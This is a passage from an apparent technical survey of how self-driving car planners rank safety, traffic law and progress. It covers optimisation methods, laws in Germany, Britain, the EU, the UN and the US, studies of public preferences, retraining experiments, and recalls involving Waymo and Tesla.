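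The developers tested W-SQP on 150 Waymo scenarios chosen for their complexity, with simulated drivers who reacted to the car. Its average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was 93.6%, compared with 93.7% for the recorded human drivers and 91.5% for a planner modelled on PDM-Closed. When all four tiers had equal weights of 10⁴, the gap between W-SQP and the human drivers grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. With equal weights of 10⁸, the gap was 1.03 points, so the benefit came from the spacing between the tiers' weights, not from large penalties.

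Despite the near-tie with human drivers, compliance with some important rules fell. Compliance with the rule against driving on non-traversable surfaces fell from 99.98% to 97.12%, while compliance with the following-distance rule rose from 85.9% to 88.5%. The first rule ranks far above the second, but a plain average lets the gain on the second offset the loss on the first, which a ranking is meant to prevent. The losses were concentrated in scenes where the car strayed farthest from the human driver's path.

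W-SQP took 28 milliseconds to compute a typical plan, but the slowest of its 28,131 plans took 5.74 seconds. With a 90-millisecond limit on the solver, the slowest took 104 milliseconds, and 11.9% of plans reached the limit. An unfinished plan can be physically impossible. In the worst case, its next position was 15.5 metres from where the vehicle model would put the car. The planner therefore uses only the plan's steering and acceleration commands and recalculates the car's next position from them.

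### Branch and bound for uncertain outcomes

The methods above score each rule on one predicted future. Wongpiromsarn's method in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* accounts for a range of possible outcomes by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold. It also computes how far its answer might be from the best one.

The method describes a trajectory by a few numbers, such as the points that shape a curve, and treats all their possible values as a box. It assumes that a rule's risk changes by at most *L* for each unit of change in those numbers. One calculation at the centre of a box then limits the risk everywhere inside it:

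risk at centre − *L* × radius ≤ risk ≤ risk at centre + *L* × radius

Suppose the driver behind should not have to brake harder than 2.75 m/s². The trajectory at the centre of a box would make that driver brake at 3.5 m/s², and the braking caused by any other trajectory in the box differs from this by at most 0.4 m/s². Every trajectory in the box therefore exceeds the threshold by at least 0.35 m/s². If the planner has already found a trajectory that exceeds it by only 0.06 m/s², it can discard the whole box.

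For each rule in turn, the planner repeatedly splits the widest remaining box in two, calculates new limits and discards any boxes it can rule out. When its time for that rule runs out, it keeps only trajectories at least as good as the best one found, then moves to the next rule. The certified gap is the difference between the lowest excess found and the lowest still possible. If those are 0.06 and 0, another trajectory could reduce the excess by at most 0.06.

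Wongpiromsarn tested this on the highway merge described earlier, with the car at 15 m/s, one vehicle 45 metres ahead and another 35 metres behind. The first trajectory exceeded the braking threshold by 0.28 m/s² and the comfort threshold by 0.6. Within 22 milliseconds, the search found a trajectory that met the collision, braking and following-gap thresholds and exceeded the comfort threshold by 0.40. The gap for the first three rules is zero because their excesses are zero, the lowest possible value. Wongpiromsarn doesn't give the gap for comfort.

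The certificates depend on *L*, which Wongpiromsarn estimated by comparing random pairs of trajectories and adding a safety factor. If the true value is higher than the estimate, the planner may discard a box that contains the best trajectory, and the stated gap will be too small. The certificates also treat the calculated risks as exact, although each comes from only 200 simulated cases.

The search was limited to 50 milliseconds, excluding the time spent calculating risks. It requested about 370 risk values per plan, so it may need up to 74,000 simulated merges. Wongpiromsarn notes that in practice a neural network usually replaces the simulations. That would be faster, but the certificates don't yet account for the network's errors.

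### Which methods are fast enough for a car

The times below come from different computers and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Method | Time per plan | How far it enforces the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 4.9 s on average | fully, if it solves every step |
| Lexicographic descent | not reported | only in the limit |
| Rank-preserving reward | 0.10 to 0.14 s | for pass-or-fail rules, except near a limit |
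| Levels and binary digits | 0.38 s on average | between levels, not within them |
| Tiered slacks | 0.03 s typical, 0.10 s at most with a time limit | as a bias only |
| Branch and bound | 0.05 s plus risk calculations | to within the certified gap |

Tiered slacks come closest to reliably producing ten plans a second, and the rank-preserving reward nearly reaches that rate with a powerful graphics processor. Halder and colleagues' planner is too slow to finish a plan in the 0.2 seconds that its simulation advances between plans. Branch and bound could be fast enough if the risk calculations were also fast enough, but the merging test doesn't show this.

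None of these tests used a real car. The closest precedent is the planner that Censi and colleagues described for nuTonomy's research car, which passed a stationary vehicle under two different rankings. Halder and colleagues plan real-world tests. W-SQP's developers still have to measure its speed on the kind of computer a vehicle carries. Their simulator supplied exact positions without sensor errors, and it had no delays in steering or braking.

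## Where the ranking comes from: statutes, traffic rules and public judgement

Someone has to choose the ranking that a planner uses to find the best trajectory. Laws supply a small part of it. Most set a standard for how safely an automated car must drive but don't specify which rule takes priority when two conflict.

### Germany: life before property, and traffic law before progress

Germany's Road Traffic Act does state an order. The *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry, covers driverless vehicles in approved areas, and parliament last amended it in May 2026. Section 1e(2) requires such a car to obey traffic law by itself. The car must also have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

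- Its purpose is to prevent and reduce harm.
- If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system takes account of their importance and puts human life first.
- If the car can't avoid endangering one person's life or another's, the system gives no further weight to personal characteristics.

This wording sets one top rule and only partly ranks the rest. Under that rule, the car must hit an empty parked car rather than risk killing a pedestrian. Whether preventing a broken wrist ranks above preventing the destruction of a lorry depends on how the designer interprets "importance". It is also unclear whether two lives count for more than one, since the number of people isn't obviously a personal characteristic.

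An ethics commission appointed by the transport ministry had recommended much the same order in 2017. Its 20 guidelines put human life above animals and property, and ruled out distinctions by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The commission also rejected offsetting one victim against another, but thought programming cars to reduce the number of injuries in general might be justifiable. Parliament left both points out of section 1e.

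The life-first order applies only when some harm is unavoidable, so it has little bearing on ordinary choices of speed. A car that passes parked vehicles at 50 km/h instead of 30 km/h is slightly more likely to kill someone, but will probably harm nobody at either speed.

A second ranking in the same section affects many more trips. It puts people's safety first, then traffic law, then progress, although a human supervisor can put progress ahead of traffic law. If the car could continue only by breaking traffic law, it must stop in the safest place it can and switch on its hazard lights. It then proposes a manoeuvre to the supervisor, who has to approve it if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre doesn't endanger road safety. The supervisor can also specify a manoeuvre in some situations, but the car must refuse any that would endanger people.

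This requires a human to approve a routine decision. If each car met a blocked lane twice an hour and each approval took 30 seconds, one supervisor doing nothing else could serve at most 60 cars. The vehicle's keeper must record how often supervisors approve such manoeuvres, so the authorities could check how much driving depends on these exceptions.

### Britain: ten principles and a careful driver

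Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim to make authorised cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make the roads safer overall. The government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles. The first covers traffic law, including speed limits and road markings. Under others, cars should behave predictably, minimise risk, and avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users.

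The draft numbers the principles but doesn't rank them. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to all ten when deciding whether a car can drive safely, and the draft gives no rule for cases where obeying the law conflicts with minimising risk.

A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, who may be tired, distracted or drunk, but it is still hard to specify. The Dutch vehicle authority, which is considering a similar standard for automated lane keeping, defines such a driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. The British government decided against a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because early fleets will be too small for anyone to tell whether they have met it.

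Careful drivers also accept some risk to save time, or they would never overtake. A standard based on their driving therefore implies how much risk is acceptable for a given time saving, but nobody has to state the amount.

The safety principles are still a draft. The government has laid the consultation on them before both Houses of Parliament, according to *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. Passenger services can start before the principles are final, under a separate permit scheme. The minister Simon Lightwood (2026) said in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that this scheme would open in spring 2026.

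### EU, UN and American rules

The EU approves fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Manufacturers must show that the driving system is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation defines this as a higher overall risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable conditions. Overall risk can fall while the risk to one group rises, as it would if a fleet of shuttles prevented three injuries a year among passengers but caused one more among cyclists. The regulation leaves traffic rules to member states, so a car with EU approval must still meet section 1e of the Road Traffic Act in Germany.

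EU law has so far limited most autonomous vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a step towards lifting that cap, starting with cars that park themselves. These may drive at no more than 30 km/h, and their designers must "avoid any negative effect on safety and traffic flow". A car that slows down for safety in a busy car park usually delays somebody, so the two requirements conflict if taken literally, and the regulation sets no priority between them. The manufacturer chooses the safety distance and, within the 30 km/h limit, the top speed.

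The UN's first regulation for fully autonomous vehicles dates from 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as number 185. Sources disagree about when it takes effect. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect within about a month, while The Straits Times gives January 2027 and the British consultation early 2027. If the later dates are right, the regulation was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to a United Nations notice (2026), it will not bind countries that have registered their disagreement.

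Like the British draft, the UN regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have each manufacturer explain how it interpreted this standard, without favouring any one method. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same standard with different rankings.

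The United States takes part through a separate 1998 agreement, for which UN negotiators drafted a parallel text. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked for comments on the draft in January 2026 in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Even if the UN forum adopts the text, each country decides how much of it to put into its own law. According to the law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), the draft requires that an automated system's driving not cause a collision and that the system try to reduce the severity of any collision it can't avoid. The draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

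In the United States, where states write their own traffic laws, California has come closer to stating a ranking. Its 2018 regulations for driverless cars required manufacturers to certify that their cars would obey the state's Vehicle Code except where breaking it was necessary to make occupants or other road users safer. This ranks safety above traffic law, and traffic law above travel time. A 2024 state law also allows police, from July 2026, to send the manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

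### Three everyday conflicts

On the highway where most people drive at 80 mph and the limit is 65, section 1e requires the car to keep to the limit, because it can continue legally at 65. The British draft supports the same answer. It also says that human driving data used to judge a car should come from drivers who follow traffic rules. A manufacturer therefore could not defend speeding by citing the average recorded driver, who drove about 3% over the limit in Bogdoll and colleagues' data.

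The choice is harder on a road where 65 really is more dangerous than 80, because the British principles on legality and on risk would then conflict. California's exception would in theory allow the car to speed only if that were necessary for safety, and the evidence on slow vehicles is too weak to show that it is. Waymo's policy of keeping to the limit except in rare situations therefore also looks legally safer.

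In Germany, if an automated car can pass a stopped delivery van only by crossing a solid line, it has to stop and ask its supervisor. In Britain, Rule 129 of the Highway Code allows drivers to cross a solid white centre line, if necessary, to pass a stationary vehicle when the road is clear. An automated car could do the same without asking anyone, although its designer would have to define "necessary" and "clear".

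A planner that ranks lane markings above progress would wait behind the van in both countries, while one that ranks progress higher would cross the line in both, which is wrong in Germany. The designer can instead keep lane markings above progress and write the British exception into the lane rule.

The UN regulation forbids unreasonable disruption to traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify what counts as unreasonable. Joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic would all be acceptable, even though other drivers have to adjust their speed.

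Those examples don't cover a car that slows down for a small gain in safety. In the earlier example, passing a row of parked cars at 30 km/h instead of 50 took 4.8 seconds longer and lowered the expected collision penalty by the equivalent of 4 seconds. If five cars are following, their drivers also lose up to 4.8 seconds each, but they pass the parked cars at 30 too, so their own risk of hitting someone falls. An official who counted only the delay would probably call the disruption unreasonable, but one who also counted the reduced risk would find the delay and the safety gain almost as evenly balanced for six cars as for one.

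### Turning a traffic rule into a formula

Section 3(2) of Germany's traffic regulations, the *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung*, prohibits motor vehicles from driving so slowly without good reason that they impede the flow of traffic. A human driver can follow this rule as written, but a planner needs it expressed as conditions it can calculate.

Engineers often write those conditions in temporal logic. Halder and colleagues explain that this removes the ambiguity of ordinary language and lets software check the result. Their planner uses signal temporal logic, which shows whether a trajectory complies and by how much, whereas the older linear temporal logic normally shows only whether it complies.

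Section 3(2) has three vague terms. The numbers below are illustrative, and the regulation supplies none of them.

| Words in the rule | A version a planner can check |
|---|---|
| "so slowly" | more than 15 km/h below the speed limit |
| "impede the flow" | another vehicle less than 2 seconds behind, for 10 seconds |
| "good reason" | anything on a fixed list, such as a red light, a slower vehicle ahead or an icy road |

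The whole rule then becomes

G( H₁₀(slow ∧ follower) ⇒ reason )

G means "at every moment", H₁₀ means "throughout the last 10 seconds", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "if … then". The formula requires the car to have a reason on the list whenever it has been slow with another vehicle close behind for 10 seconds.

To measure a violation, each part gets a score that is positive when that part is true. "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, and H₁₀ takes the lowest score over the 10 seconds. "If A then B" is the same as "not A, or B", so it takes the higher of B's score and the negative of A's score. A true-or-false condition scores plus infinity when true and minus infinity when false.

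Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and the car spends 12 seconds passing the parked cars at 30, with another car one second behind. The threshold for "slow" is 35 km/h, so that part scores 35 − 30 = 5. The follower condition is true and scores infinity, and the lower of the two is 5. If nothing on the list applies, the rule scores

max(−5, −∞) = −5

The car breaks the rule by 5 km/h. If the list includes "parked cars that hide the pavement", the score is max(−5, +∞) = +∞, and the car complies fully.

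The formula is exact, but the trade between speed and safety now depends on what the engineer put on the list, and a court might later read "good reason" differently. Longer lists don't fully solve this because, as Halder and colleagues note, it is often impractical to work out in advance how every combination of rules might conflict. They rank the rules and let the planner resolve conflicts as they arise. They also cite user studies that question how easily people can interpret specifications written in signal temporal logic, which is a problem if regulators are meant to check them.

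### What people prefer

If the law leaves much of the ranking open, designers could ask the public. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of drives in 92 scenarios, and scored every drive on 14 rules written by experts. They then compared a rulebook written without using the responses with statistical models fitted to the responses, including decision trees and logistic regression. The models could predict most choices from the 14 scores alone. The rulebook was somewhat less accurate, but the reasons for its predictions were easier to follow.

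The participants often disagreed. The median participant sided with the majority in about 84% of comparisons, so even a ranking that always matched the majority would go against a typical participant in about one comparison in six. If everyone agreed with the majority at that rate, independently of one another, any two people would give the same answer about 73% of the time.

Disagreement can also make it impossible for any ranking to follow the majority. Suppose three groups of equal size compare three ways of dealing with the delivery van:

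| Group | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wait | cross the line | squeeze past in the lane |
| 2 | cross the line | squeeze past in the lane | wait |
| 3 | squeeze past in the lane | wait | cross the line |

Two thirds prefer waiting to crossing, two thirds prefer crossing to squeezing past, and two thirds prefer squeezing past to waiting. Each group's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Censi and colleagues proved that a rulebook's preferences can't form a cycle, so every rulebook must contradict at least one of these majorities or leave the choice open. A perfect score may therefore be impossible however well the designer orders the rules, though this doesn't establish how often real preferences form such cycles.

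The people in such studies also have nothing at stake and, like those who provide other preference data, can't see small differences in crash risk. Their choices are therefore better evidence about lane position and courtesy than about how much risk is acceptable.

British researchers have asked about the overall standard instead. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured a "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it, though people who answer consultations aren't a representative sample. For the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, researchers held six workshops in three places. Support for the standard was moderate, and grew once participants understood that it was higher than average driving. Many found the phrase ambiguous. They described good driving more by behaviour, such as choosing a speed that suits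 the conditions, than by crash statistics.

A survey by DG Cities, which the British consultation also cites, found that safety wasn't a priority for many respondents, but that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly increase public support. Designers can't work out from these findings how many seconds of delay people would accept to avoid a given risk.

### Who should set the priorities

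The main argument for having regulators set the ranking is that it affects people who can't choose it, such as pedestrians. A common ranking would also make cars from different companies easier to predict. In Iowa State University's article, Wongpiromsarn adds that after a crash, regulators and courts could ask whether the car had followed the priorities they said mattered most.

That works only if regulators state the priorities clearly enough to check. Words such as "careful", "unreasonable" and "importance" leave much of the decision to the manufacturer. Ranking rules without setting thresholds creates a similar problem, as the pedestrian example showed.

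Manufacturers know things a regulator doesn't, such as how hard a particular car can brake in the wet and how often its sensors miss a cyclist. They can also revise a ranking quickly when new evidence appears. But they have a financial interest in speed. A company that saves ten seconds on each of half a million weekly rides gains nearly 1,400 hours of vehicle time a week. Much of any added risk falls on people outside its cars.

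Users have a reasonable claim to make some of these choices themselves. A passenger knows whether a trip is urgent and whether hard braking makes them feel sick, and human drivers already choose how fast to drive within the law. Reward conditioning would make it easy to build a setting that passengers could adjust. But if passengers could make their own car less cautious, they could put other people at risk, and those people could do little to protect themselves, just as careful cars could do little against careless ones in Sisask et al.'s simulator.

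These arguments support dividing the job. Regulators would set the order of the main rules and the limits on risk to people outside the car. Manufacturers would fill in the lower ranks and show that their cars stay within the limits. Passengers would choose comfort and, where the limits allow, speed. Slutsky's proposal that manufacturers add priorities beneath those set by law covers part of this, but the law would also have to set the risk limits.

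The British government's objection to numerical targets is stronger for crash rates, which take many millions of kilometres to measure, than for limits on behaviour. An examiner can check in an afternoon how fast a car passes a row of parked vans or how much room it leaves a cyclist. The EU already sets one such limit, a 30 km/h cap for self-parking cars.

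## Whether the safety priority survives retraining, new settings and public roads

An examiner's test applies only to the software version, driving style and streets used in it, and all three can change after a car enters service. Further training can fix one kind of failure and make another more common. An update meant to shorten trips or smooth the ride may unintentionally change how much risk the car accepts. An owner can select a faster driving style, and the company can send its cars to a city whose traffic differs from anything in their training.

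A planner keeps its safety priority after retraining, in a new setting or on public roads if it still gives up as much time to avoid the same estimated risk. More crashes don't prove that the priority has changed. For example, if a new camera misses more cyclists, the car will hit more of them even though its priority is the same.

### Retrying failed drives in other styles

Policies trained by self-play often fail by waiting too long. In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from a policy that took its reward weights as an input and had already trained on 100 billion simulated steps. They tested it in 1,000 of the most interactive nine-second scenes in Waymo's recordings, with eight kinds of simulated traffic. The policy reached its goal without causing a collision or leaving the road in 68.4% of runs, ran out of time in 23.1% and caused a collision in 3.8%.

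Their method, CounterPlay, gives the policy another attempt at drives it has failed in training:

1. The software goes back to an earlier moment, up to six seconds before the failure. It picks the latest stored moment at which the value function was still at least halfway between its peak and its value at the failure. If the value peaked at 0.8 and had fallen to 0.2, the retry starts from the last stored moment with a value of 0.5 or more.
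2. From there the policy drives once in its original style and once in each of five styles, from cautious to aggressive. All six runs use the same random draws, so chance explains less of the difference between them.
3. The software ranks the retries, rejects any that made things worse for another vehicle, and picks the best of the rest.
4. It runs that retry again with new random draws and discards it if it fails.
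5. Training then teaches the policy to choose the same actions under its normal setting. Researchers call this distillation.

Ordinary self-play continues alongside the retries. The procedure took a billion further steps, equal to 1% of the original training, and about 27% of them were used for retries.

The ranking in the third step is a lexicographic order with completion at the top. It compares first whether the car reached its goal without crashing or leaving the road, then how many other vehicles crashed or left the road, and then arrival time. In this illustration, no other vehicle crashed in the original drive:

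| Retry | Car completes its drive | Other vehicles that crash | Arrival | Rank | Passes the separate test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0 | 8 s | 1 | yes |
| B | yes | 1 | 5 s | 2 | no |
| C | no | 0 | never | 3 | yes |

Retry B outranks C even though another driver crashes in B. Without A, the ranking alone would train the policy to drive like B. The separate test prevents this by rejecting any retry in which another vehicle has a new crash or road departure, or has one earlier than in the original drive.

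If another vehicle crashed six seconds into the original drive, the test still passes a retry in which that vehicle crashes at the same moment but twice as fast. The test also doesn't count forcing someone to brake hard. A single repeat catches few unreliable retries, because one that ends in a crash 10% of the time has an 81% chance of passing both runs. The repeat does seem to help, since leaving it out raised the final policy's at-fault collision rate from 2.57% to 3.1%.

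### What the extra training did to collisions

The benchmark scores each run from 0 to 100. A run scores zero if the car misses its goal, causes a collision or leaves the road. Otherwise the score depends on lane alignment, lane centring and comfort. A car that misses its goal by waiting too long therefore scores the same as one that causes a crash, so the score alone is a poor measure of safety.

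Wei and colleagues compared CounterPlay with several other methods given the same amount of extra training. Continued self-play extends the policy's ordinary training. Aggressive distillation trains the normal setting to imitate the aggressive style, without a search for failures or a check on other vehicles. Cautious distillation does the same with the cautious style. Each cell shows the average score and, after the slash, the percentage of runs with an at-fault collision.

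| Policy | Normal setting | Halfway | Aggressive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.53 / 3.75% | 64.21 / 4.03% | 69.85 / 4.38% |
| Continued self-play | 58.69 / 2.17% | 64.73 / 2.75% | 69.49 / 3.12% |
| Aggressive distillation | 65.44 / 4.46% | 70.07 / 4.62% | 66.22 / 5.08% |
| Cautious distillation | 61.18 / 1.86% | 65.83 / 1.90% | 68.94 / 2.20% |
| CounterPlay | 66.61 / 2.57% | 73.55 / 1.79% | 73.60 / 1.92% |

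Aggressive distillation is the clearest case of the safety priority changing. In the normal setting, the score rose by seven points and at-fault collisions by about a fifth. A developer who watched only the score would have called this an improvement, and the setting would still have been labelled "normal".

CounterPlay had about a third fewer collisions than the original policy. Continued self-play had fewer still in the normal setting, at 2.17% against CounterPlay's 2.57%, but CounterPlay completed about ten more drives in every 100. That is roughly 26 extra completed drives for each extra collision. The difference in collisions between the two methods is larger than the typical variation between training runs, but with only three runs of each, it could still be chance.

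The checks on retries probably help reduce collisions. When the researchers allowed only aggressive retries but kept the other steps, the collision rate was 3.06%, compared with 4.46% for aggressive distillation. The two methods also train on different moments, so the checks may not explain the whole gap.

All these rates are far too high for a real street. An at-fault collision in 2.57% of nine-second runs is about one every six minutes of driving, though the scenes were chosen for their difficulty. Wei and colleagues tried the method on only one starting policy and did not measure how other vehicles fared around the finished policy. They suggest measuring this to find out whether the protection built into training carries over.

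### When the owner chooses the style

In the original policy, the aggressive setting completed more and crashed more, as its label suggested. After CounterPlay, the normal setting had the highest collision rate of the three. The difference between normal and halfway is much larger than the variation between training runs, but the difference between normal and aggressive is less certain. Wei and colleagues do not explain the reversal. A company that retrains a policy with adjustable styles would have to test every setting again, because the gentler setting may no longer be the safer one.

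Tesla already lets drivers choose a speed profile for Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and accelerates but needs human supervision in customers' cars. EVXL's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla’s ‘Mad Max’ FSD Mode After Drivers Report Routine Speeding* (2025) quotes release notes from 16 October 2025 in which Tesla promises that the Mad Max profile will bring "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the existing Hurry profile. According to Insurance Business' *Tesla's 'Mad Max' mode draws scrutiny*, Tesla first tried a Mad Max profile in 2018 and brought it back alongside a slower one called Sloth.

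Tesla's Mad Max mode is designed to let drivers give speed more priority relative to safety, and the drivers who choose it are the ones who save time. Some drivers have posted clips of cars in this mode travelling well above the speed limit and passing stop signs without stopping, though clips can't establish how often this happens. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that the US road safety agency, NHTSA, asked Tesla for information and said that the human at the wheel "is fully responsible" for obeying traffic law. That statement assigns responsibility but doesn't address how much risk the mode adds for people outside the car.

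Tesla's earlier recall over rolling stops is easier to interpret because engineers had written the behaviour and its conditions into the software. In 2022 Tesla recalled more than 50,000 cars whose FSD software could roll through some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) when it detected nobody nearby. The cars had detected the stop signs, but the software gave saving a few seconds priority over making a full stop.

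### Unfamiliar traffic and places

The policy in the CounterPlay experiment was originally trained only with copies of itself. Wei and colleagues also tested it with other kinds of traffic, including vehicles that follow simple rules, a learned model of human traffic, and replayed recordings of real drivers. The table gives scores in the normal setting for six of the eight kinds.

| Other vehicles | Original | Continued self-play | CounterPlay |
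|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original, aggressive | 68.48 | 69.47 | 76.44 |
| Copies of the original, normal | 60.64 | 61.93 | 70.22 |
| Copies of the original, cautious | 49.39 | 51.00 | 56.65 |
| Simple rule-followers | 48.95 | 50.92 | 59.73 |
| Learned model of human traffic | 59.00 | 56.82 | 65.53 |
| Replayed human drivers | 55.68 | 53.53 | 63.51 |
| Average of all eight | 58.53 | 58.69 | 66.61 |

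Continued self-play barely changed the average score. The policy improved among copies of the original but scored about two points lower in both kinds of traffic that came from human driving. CounterPlay improved in all eight kinds. This is good evidence that its gains don't depend on familiar traffic, but weaker evidence about safety, because the researchers reported only scores for each traffic type, not crashes or timeouts. A policy that crashed more among human drivers could still have scored higher by timing out less.

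Tests in unfamiliar places have gone worse. The Tartu policies scored far below Gigaflow on CARLA, partly because the maps were new to them. The policy that Girgis and colleagues trained with caps on risk caused crashes more often in synthetic test scenes than in real ones. Both results show a loss of skill, but not whether the policies' willingness to trade safety for time had changed.

Speed would help to distinguish the two. When predictions become less certain, the estimated risk at a given speed usually rises, so a planner with a stable priority should slow down. If a car crashes more often in a new city but drives as fast as before, either it doesn't detect that its predictions have become less reliable, or it accepts more risk than it used to. Giving the planner exact positions and calibrated probabilities in a simulator would show which.

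Waymo's cars now drive in 15 American cities and keep meeting situations for which they have no predefined response, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

### Waymo's assertive driving and the school buses

In 2025 passengers and pedestrians in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars had become less hesitant. One pedestrian said a car had started accelerating as soon as he was past its front, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025). Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive", which it needed in order to expand in a busy city. He thinks overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

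electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) lists closer passing and quicker overtaking, along with illegal U-turns and rolling stops that the Journal had documented. Waymo maintains that it designs its cars to respect the rules of the road and did not set out to bend them, the Journal's reporter told NPR in an interview carried by WUKY (2025).

A car can drive more assertively without giving safety a lower priority. If better prediction halves the uncertainty about where a cyclist will be, the car can pass closer at the same estimated risk. Waymo has said that it deliberately changed the driving style to help its cars cope with traffic, but its statements don't show whether the cars now accept more risk per second saved. The illegal manoeuvres could be side effects of the change or unrelated mistakes.

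The school-bus recall is much better documented. American drivers must stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. Michigan Public (2025) reports that schools in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes, one of them while a student was still in the road.

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, when some cars were waiting for a school bus, the software classified them as blocking the bus and drove them past it to clear the road.

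This happened without any engineer needing to change the ranking. The software could already rank getting out of a bus's way above staying stopped, and the new predictions brought the two into conflict in practice. The cars had detected the bus and slowed or stopped for it, so failed detection can't be the explanation.

Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October, while analysing a rise in how often cars passed buses with the stop arm out. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed a fix that stops the software from ranking "moving to avoid impeding vehicles" above staying put for a school bus. Waymo knows of 12 citations and no collisions. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, the Austin schools listed at least five more violations after Waymo told them of a fix. Some may have involved cars that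 didn't have the update yet, or the fix may have been incomplete.

### Wrong priority or failure to recognise

Other cases are harder to assign to a single cause. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones, and on 18 May seven more in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the Phoenix cars did not recognise the signs. It says the software in the Bay Area cars may have wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

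If a planner wrongly ranks distance from a swerving lorry above staying out of a coned lane, it will steer between the cones to gain a metre. A car that never identified the cones would follow the same path. Waymo's June update improved recognition, ranked construction zones higher relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Making these changes together was sensible for safety, but no one can tell from the later record which one mattered.

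The problem came back. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that at least eight similar incidents happened between 1 October and 6 November, when Waymo issued another update, and that three cars entered lanes closed off with cones a few days later. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. It also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol officers while they were slowing traffic, a case described in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo said the construction-site incidents caused no injuries or collisions. The ban was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, for closed lanes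 and for intersections where people direct traffic.

An incident on a flooded road gives stronger evidence of a fault in the response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The software may have underestimated the depth, or it may have rated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous. As a temporary measure, Waymo kept its cars away from places and weather with a high risk of flooding, so the planner faces this choice less often.

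NHTSA's investigation of Tesla also has to distinguish perception faults from planning faults. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations with FSD engaged, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car entered an intersection against a red light and then crashed, according to Carrier Management (2025). The agency opened the inquiry before Tesla released the Mad Max profile, so the profile can't have caused these cases. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it would assess whether FSD can detect signals, signs and lane markings and whether it responds to them appropriately. A car that runs a red light may have mistaken it for green, which is a perception fault, or identified it correctly and gone anyway, which is a planning fault and possibly a fault in its priorities.

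A second Tesla inquiry is mainly about perception. NHTSA is examining how FSD performs in glare, fog and other poor visibility, after nine crashes, one of them fatal. CleanTechnica's *NHTSA Elevates Tesla FSD Probe To Engineering Analysis* (2026) reports that the inquiry may involve 3.2 million vehicles.

In October 2026 the agency also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes among an estimated 1,000 vehicles. If the allegation is true, the cars might be missing the signs or using a map without the zone's hours. They might also be following a speed setting that tolerates some excess, the only one of these causes that would involve how the planner weighs speed against safety.

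### What sudden braking costs

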